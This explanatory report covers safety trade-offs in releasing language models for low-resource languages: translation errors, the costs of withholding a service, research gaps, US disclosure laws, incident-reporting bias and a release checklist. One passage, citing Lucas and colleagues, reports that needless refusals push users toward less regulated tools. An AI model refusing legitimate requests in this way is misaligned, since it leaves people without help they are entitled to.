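Publishing a list of the languages in which a developer has tested a model costs almost nothing and lets buyers compare models. The list is useful only if "tested" is clearly defined, such as by a minimum number of prompts and a check by native speakers. Otherwise a developer could list a language after running a few translated questions.

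Answering through translation uses the model's English safeguards, but the software has to translate both the question and the answer correctly. If it preserves the meaning of 90% of messages in each direction and the errors are independent, both translations will be right in only 81% of exchanges. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives examples of errors Google's Gemini made when translating Nigerian Fulfulde into English. A question about shortness of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?", and a sentence about measuring mortality became a claim that people were using tricks to inflate the death toll. Results for Lingala and Oromo were significantly better, but still only borderline usable.

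Nigatu and colleagues had a language model simplify English sentences before translating them into Amharic and Tigrinya, and separately tried translating through Arabic, a related language. Both methods reduced life-threatening errors but didn't eliminate them, and the Tigrinya word for "insecticide" still replaced "antibiotics". The language model also added details. It changed "stump" to "remaining part of your hand", although the original didn't specify which limb the patient had lost.

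Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, also object that translation can remove the cultural context a filter needs to recognise harm, which matters most for local slurs and euphemisms. They also cite processing costs up to 5.6 times as high for some scripts, but this argument is weaker because a model that answers directly in those languages has to process the same scripts.

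### The case against withholding

Withholding a model doesn't make people's questions go away. Some will ask in English, some will give up, and some will use a different chatbot. If people ask the same questions wherever they go, withholding increases the number of unsafe answers when:

share of users who switch × unsafe rate of the alternative > unsafe rate of the withheld model

If the withheld model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time and the alternative does so 40% of the time, withholding leads to more unsafe answers once more than a quarter of users switch. If the alternative's rate is below 10%, switching can't increase the number of unsafe answers, but people still lose the help they were getting.

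Lucas and colleagues warn that needless refusals push users towards less regulated tools, and rejecting a whole language would presumably do the same. They don't measure how many people switch, and the works they cite on this point are about social media moderation, so the share in the formula remains a guess until a developer surveys its own users.

People could lose substantial help if a model is not released. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious work, and where institutions were short of staff, the models had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists. Interviewees in these regions generally saw the effects on their communities as positive. But this reliance also makes errors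 more serious, because nobody else may be available to catch them.

Health services face the same dilemma. According to *Can AI Close the Global Health Gap*, South Africa's MomConnect programme, which has reached more than five million pregnant women since 2014, uses language models to sort health questions and flag urgent ones. Removing the model would put more work on understaffed call centres, but keeping one that misinterprets a local expression for labour could delay urgent care.

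A developer can often restrict one function in a language instead of withholding the whole service. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave few unsafe answers in a chat test but many to Igbo requests when it could open web pages. Its developer could offer Igbo speakers chat without web access until the model is safer with it. Withholding the whole service is easiest to justify where the model can barely write the language, because people then lose little.

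### Whom researchers test for

Anyone choosing among these options needs test results, but most safety research covers English. Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and excluded the 28% that were not about safety. English-only papers outnumbered papers that covered other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English.

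Other languages were mostly studied in large groups, which makes it hard to study any one closely. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so a buyer could easily assume their findings apply to every language.

Lucas and colleagues searched more widely and found that only 18 of the 207 studies they reviewed, about 9%, meaningfully tested low-resource languages. They call the other 189 English-only or English-dominant, although elsewhere they say this group also includes other high-resource languages. Because they searched only publications written in English, they argue that the true share of work on low-resource languages is probably even lower than 9%. But such a search misses papers written in languages like Indonesian or Swahili, so the true share could just as well be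 higher.

They make several proposals that would help with a release decision:

- Developers should publish two rates for each language and place: how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses legitimate requests. Fluent speakers should review the results.
- Tests should cover about 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each class of the Joshi ranking.
- Developers should publish the gap between English and each other language, and the largest gap. If a model misses a safety threshold in some language, its documentation should say so.
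- Regulators should require safety results by language for widely used systems.

A model's rates of unsafe answers are more useful than the gaps between languages, which can be small for a model that is unsafe in every language. The case for urgency depends heavily on one experiment, the 2024 GPT-4 test by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, and Lucas and colleagues themselves call for other researchers to repeat it with more languages.

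Publishing rates by place requires deciding who defines harm. Lucas and colleagues would apply common standards everywhere to harms such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, and let communities define local ones such as caste slurs. This seems workable for a regulator, although communities may disagree among themselves about political or religious speech.

### What laws and official bodies expect

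Two American states, including California, require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to disclose which languages those models support. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It requires developers to publish a "transparency report" when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

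New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the seven items that the act requires in a transparency report. They include the supported languages but not safety results by language. A developer could therefore name 50 languages in the report without giving safety results for any of them.

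A developer may call a language "supported" because it has tested the model carefully in that language, or only because the model can write in it. In *Can the bot really 'speak your language'?*, Bhatia and Vashistha (2026) write that large developers claim support for 20 or even more than 100 languages but often rely on translated tests of general knowledge. The Bengali version of one such test still includes material on the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Bhatia and Vashistha urge the Indian government to promote tests written in local languages.

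The government institutes behind the joint test give similar advice. Vij and colleagues suggest that developers train and test with material originally written in the languages of the countries where they release a model, especially the languages they officially support. The advice is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

The Cantonese work in that test shows why the country matters as well as the language. The translators wrote the prompts for Hong Kong, but the Canadian team judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about misuse no longer worked as tests under Canadian law. A Cantonese result from one place may therefore not be enough to approve a service in another.

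International discussions have not yet settled what a safety test should cover. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) describes the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The safety session focused on making national rules compatible. Delegates from the Global South argued about who writes the rules, and one from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was doing so. Orembo is concerned that a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause harm, for example through medical translation in a language that nobody tested.

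### Why incident reports miss harm

A developer might release a model early and correct problems as reports come in. Gaikwad accepts that this can work but argues that it works unevenly, because a report depends on who makes it, in what language and to which institution. Public incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so a harmful answer in Yoruba is unlikely to appear in them unless an English-language outlet covers it.

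In the invented example, suppose a database records one in every 50,000 unsafe answers from language A and one in every 200 from language B. The database would then contain four incidents from A and ten from B, although A had 100 times as many unsafe answers. A regulator who relied on it would mistakenly investigate B instead of A.

Social media companies have a similar problem. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20*, says that a moderation system that can't process a language is less likely to send a post in that language to a human reviewer. It depends instead on signals such as images and user complaints. A former TikTok moderator in Kenya, who spoke Amharic, had to review videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and other languages he didn't understand. If the pictures looked harmless and nobody had complained, he usually left the video up. TikTok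 declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover.

Chatbots are probably harder to monitor through user reports than public videos are. Many people can see and report a video, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer. If that person has no other source of medical advice, they may never learn that the answer was wrong. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in a language.

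### A release checklist

1. **Define the service.** Write down the language, country, expected users and uses. Include dialects and mixed language if people will use them.
2. **Estimate the exposure.** Calculate it separately for each serious type of harm, using a low and a high value for every number you are unsure of.
3. **Set limits before testing.** You need limits for unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests and dangerous health errors. Compare them with the upper end of the margin of error. For example, 9 unsafe answers out of 300 is a rate of 3%, but the true rate could be as high as 5.6%, so this result doesn't establish that a model meets a 5% limit.
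4. **Test the finished service in each language.** Include its instructions, filters, translation software and tools. Buyers should ask for results in their own users' languages, since a developer's average may hide or omit them. Anthropic's published rates, for instance, combine seven languages, none of them low-resource.
5. **Check ordinary questions.** Have clinicians who speak the language write and review health questions, including everyday descriptions of emergencies. Do the same with lawyers or teachers if people will rely on the service for their kind of work.
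6. **Find out what people would use instead.** Test the likeliest alternative on the same prompts before you decide to withhold a model.
7. **Restrict the part that fails.** Turn off web access or medical advice in that language if the rest of the service meets your limits.
8. **Publish the results by language.** Give the number of prompts, the rates and the date, and name the languages you haven't tested.
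9. **Look for harm after release.** Let people report problems in their own language, and pay a local organisation to collect reports from those who won't contact the company. Have native speakers read a random sample of conversations, with the users' consent.
10. **Decide in advance when to test again and when to pull back.** Repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or a filter changes. Name the person who can restrict the service if a result exceeds the limits.
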